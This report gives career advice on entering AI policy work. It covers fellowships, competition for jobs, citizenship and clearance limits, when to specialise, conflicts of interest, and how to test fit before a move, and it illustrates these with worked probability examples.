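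80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* advises against starting in a junior civil service job, because promotion usually takes a long time. It describes state governments as less competitive and much faster than the federal one. Think tanks, contractors such as RAND, auditors and AI companies also employ policy staff. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in a May 2026 interview that many organisations it surveyed were short of people for non-research jobs managing staff, money and offices.

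Fellowships are the main route into AI governance for people from other fields. The best known, the Horizon Fellowship, places experts in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), the 2027 round pays $78,000 a year to junior fellows, $130,000 to those with about three years' experience or a PhD, and at least $190,000 to a new group of senior fellows with 12 or more years' experience. Applicants do not need policy experience. More than 90 per cent of former fellows went on to full-time jobs in policy and government, but the programme selects people who were already likely to do so.

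IAPS offers up to 45 three-month places, with stipends of $18,000 or $24,000. Its applied track is for people who have worked in government, grantmaking or operations, so it would suit the democracy-aid worker. *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, from the research organisation GovAI, also invites experienced professionals from neighbouring fields. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 technologists placed in congressional offices in 2026, including people with backgrounds in climate resilience and defence. Euronews (2025) reported a much larger government plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists for one- or two-year terms, but their task is to modernise the government's own technology, which is mostly not AI governance.

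Fellowship places are few compared with the number of people who might want them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service planned to place 35 fellows in 2026, its largest group so far, according to its *Senior Program Associate*. Adding one round at IAPS and one at TechCongress brings the total to about 95 places.

The wider job market is crowded too. Recruiters now handle about 291 applications for each hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to Axios (2026). Central Washington University's *What 2025 taught us about the labor market* (2026) reports that government employers cut their job postings more sharply than any others in 2025. Neither finding is specific to AI policy. If each application has a 2 per cent chance of success, 25 applications give about a 40 per cent chance of at least one offer. The true chance is lower, because different employers will often reject an applicant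 for the same weakness.

A field can have too many applicants and still have too few experts. In a notice on Opportunity Desk, Horizon said the government had been slow to act on AI security partly because it lacked staff who know about AI and cybersecurity, and it offered experienced people placements as soon as possible. A security engineer therefore has a much better chance of being hired than an equally keen generalist.

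Experience transfers best when it includes knowledge of how government works or of a relevant technology. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a Marine Corps pilot who works on autonomous aircraft and a professor of public management. Negotiating, drafting rules and managing budgets are useful in any policy area. Detailed knowledge of warhead design or carbon accounting transfers much less well, except to jobs that combine the old area with the new one.

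Nationality can rule out many posts. Normally, only American citizens and nationals can take competitive federal jobs, according to OPM's *Do I have to be a US citizen to apply?*, and Congress often restricts hiring foreigners for other federal posts. Many think tanks accept non-citizens, and some congressional offices can hire permanent residents. IAPS accepts remote fellows from many countries but does not sponsor visas. Most foreigners have close to no chance of getting an American federal job, so a post in London, Brussels or their own capital is a better target.

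Getting a security clearance can take more than a year, which is over a fifth of a five-year horizon. A donation to one party's candidate can exclude someone from political posts under the other party. Committee staff usually have more influence when their party is in the majority, so the change of control in January 2027 improves the prospects of Democratic staff and worsens those of Republican staff.

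### Being ready when policy can change

A policy window is a short period, like those after Sputnik and the anthrax attacks, when a change that was politically impossible becomes possible. 80,000 Hours points out that specialists in biological risks very quickly became trusted advisers because of COVID-19. People who start learning a subject when the window opens are often too late.

Longer training increases the chance of missing an important policy window. If there is a 15 per cent chance each year that such a window opens, the chance of missing the first one is 28 per cent during a two-year master's degree and 56 per cent during a five-year doctorate.

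A law passed during a policy window can also target the wrong danger. Congress passed major opioid laws in 2016 and 2018 that mainly concerned prescriptions, but deaths kept rising until 2022 because illegal fentanyl had become the main cause. A staff member who sees such a change coming while the bill can still be amended can be far more useful than one who only helps it pass.

Advisers disagree about whether young people should specialise in AI straight away. *Your goal isn't really to get a job* argues that newcomers should first earn trust by doing excellent work on whatever topics they are assigned. 80,000 Hours also warns against considering only AI posts early on, since an intern who answers phones in Congress may learn more about policy than one with an AI job title. But it recommends that people focus on AI sooner if they expect the most important decisions to be made within three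 to five years. Its general advice has also shifted, according to the EA Forum's *Career capital*, from skills that are useful in many jobs towards those most useful in the highest-impact ones.

Whether to gain general policy experience before specialising in AI governance depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose three years of general policy work would make someone 50 per cent more productive in AI governance afterwards, and that AI governance work matters only until transformative AI arrives. Specialising at once is then better if AI arrives within nine years, and starting with general work is better if it arrives later. If one unit is a year of AI governance work without the general experience, and AI arrives in five years, starting with general work yields 3 units and specialising at once yields 5. If AI arrives in 15 years, the figures are 18 and 15. Someone who thinks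 these two dates are equally likely should be almost indifferent, because the two routes average 10.5 and 10 units.

Todd similarly argues that not everyone needs to plan for the fastest scenario. A new graduate will have little influence before 2029 in any case, while a senior official could have a great deal. For many young people, the best option is a generalist job that involves some AI work, such as working for a legislator who sits on a technology committee.

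### Who pays for the job

AI companies know more about their systems than anyone else, and a policy manager inside one may be able to improve its testing without waiting for a law. But the job creates a conflict of interest. 80,000 Hours warned in 2023 that someone with strong ties to the companies may find it hard to conclude that AI development should slow down, or to say so in public. For example, a manager with $500,000 in company shares would lose $100,000 if a licensing law cut the share price by a fifth.

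Working for an advocacy group does not always avoid the problem. Public First Action, for example, got half its money from Anthropic. An applicant can ask who approves publications, whether the organisation has ever opposed its main funder, and whether the contract limits criticism after leaving. Clear answers do not remove the conflict, but it is a bad sign if the organisation refuses to give them. Government jobs have a different constraint. White House staff, for instance, have to advance the administration's policies even when they disagree with them.

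### Testing a move before making it

Small tests can settle many doubts before anyone resigns. 80,000 Hours suggests starting with a few hours of reading and a conversation with someone in the field, followed by about 20 hours of books and further conversations, then a project of one to four weeks, and only then an internship or degree. For AI policy, the project could be a two-page memo on a current bill, sent to three people who work on the bill.

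Some programmes are good tests of fit because they cost little. Harvard FAS's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised three days of meetings with policy staff in Washington, with travel and accommodation paid. Horizon runs a nine-month online course with a mentor, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Applications for several of these programmes closed between June and August 2026. If the next rounds follow the same calendar, someone who starts preparing in December will have about six months.

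The nuclear specialist's case shows the value of testing fit before moving. Suppose AI work is three times as valuable per unit of productivity, and the specialist is equally likely to reach 75 or 25 per cent of present productivity after moving. Without more information, moving yields 16.4 units on average and staying yields 15. With a perfect test, the specialist would move only in the good case, which raises the average to 17.7. That gain of 1.2 units is more than a year's work, while a month-long project takes less than a tenth of a year. Real tests are far from perfect, but this one would be worthwhile even if it gave only a tenth of the possible benefit.

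Applying for jobs is a way to test fit, because employers have seen many people succeed and fail. One person's verdict is unreliable, so 80,000 Hours recommends averaging at least five. Interviews are better evidence of fit than offers. A suitable candidate with a 2 per cent chance of an offer from each application would get no offers from 25 applications 60 per cent of the time. If that candidate had a 10 per cent chance of an interview from each application, they would get no interviews from 25 applications only 7 per cent of the time.

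A job is probably a bad choice if the applicant cannot describe an ordinary day in it, or would not want the job if they could not tell anyone about it. Other warning signs are that people a few years ahead in the field advise against it, or that nobody can explain how the work would change what a government or company does. Someone who has done independent research for a month or so without encouraging feedback is usually better off trying something else. Exhaustion is common in government because hours are long and colleagues change often, so a person who already dreads the work after a quiet first month should take that seriously.

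Before starting, the person should write down a review date and the results that would change the decision. The nuclear specialist might stop searching after six months if 25 applications have produced no interviews, and return to nuclear policy at the end of the year if there is no offer. After a successful move, the next review could come at the two-year mark, when productivity should be approaching half its old level. If it is still at 25 per cent and unlikely to rise, the original case for moving no longer holds at a ratio of 4.5. But the year of searching can't be recovered, so the specialist should compare only the years that remain in each job.
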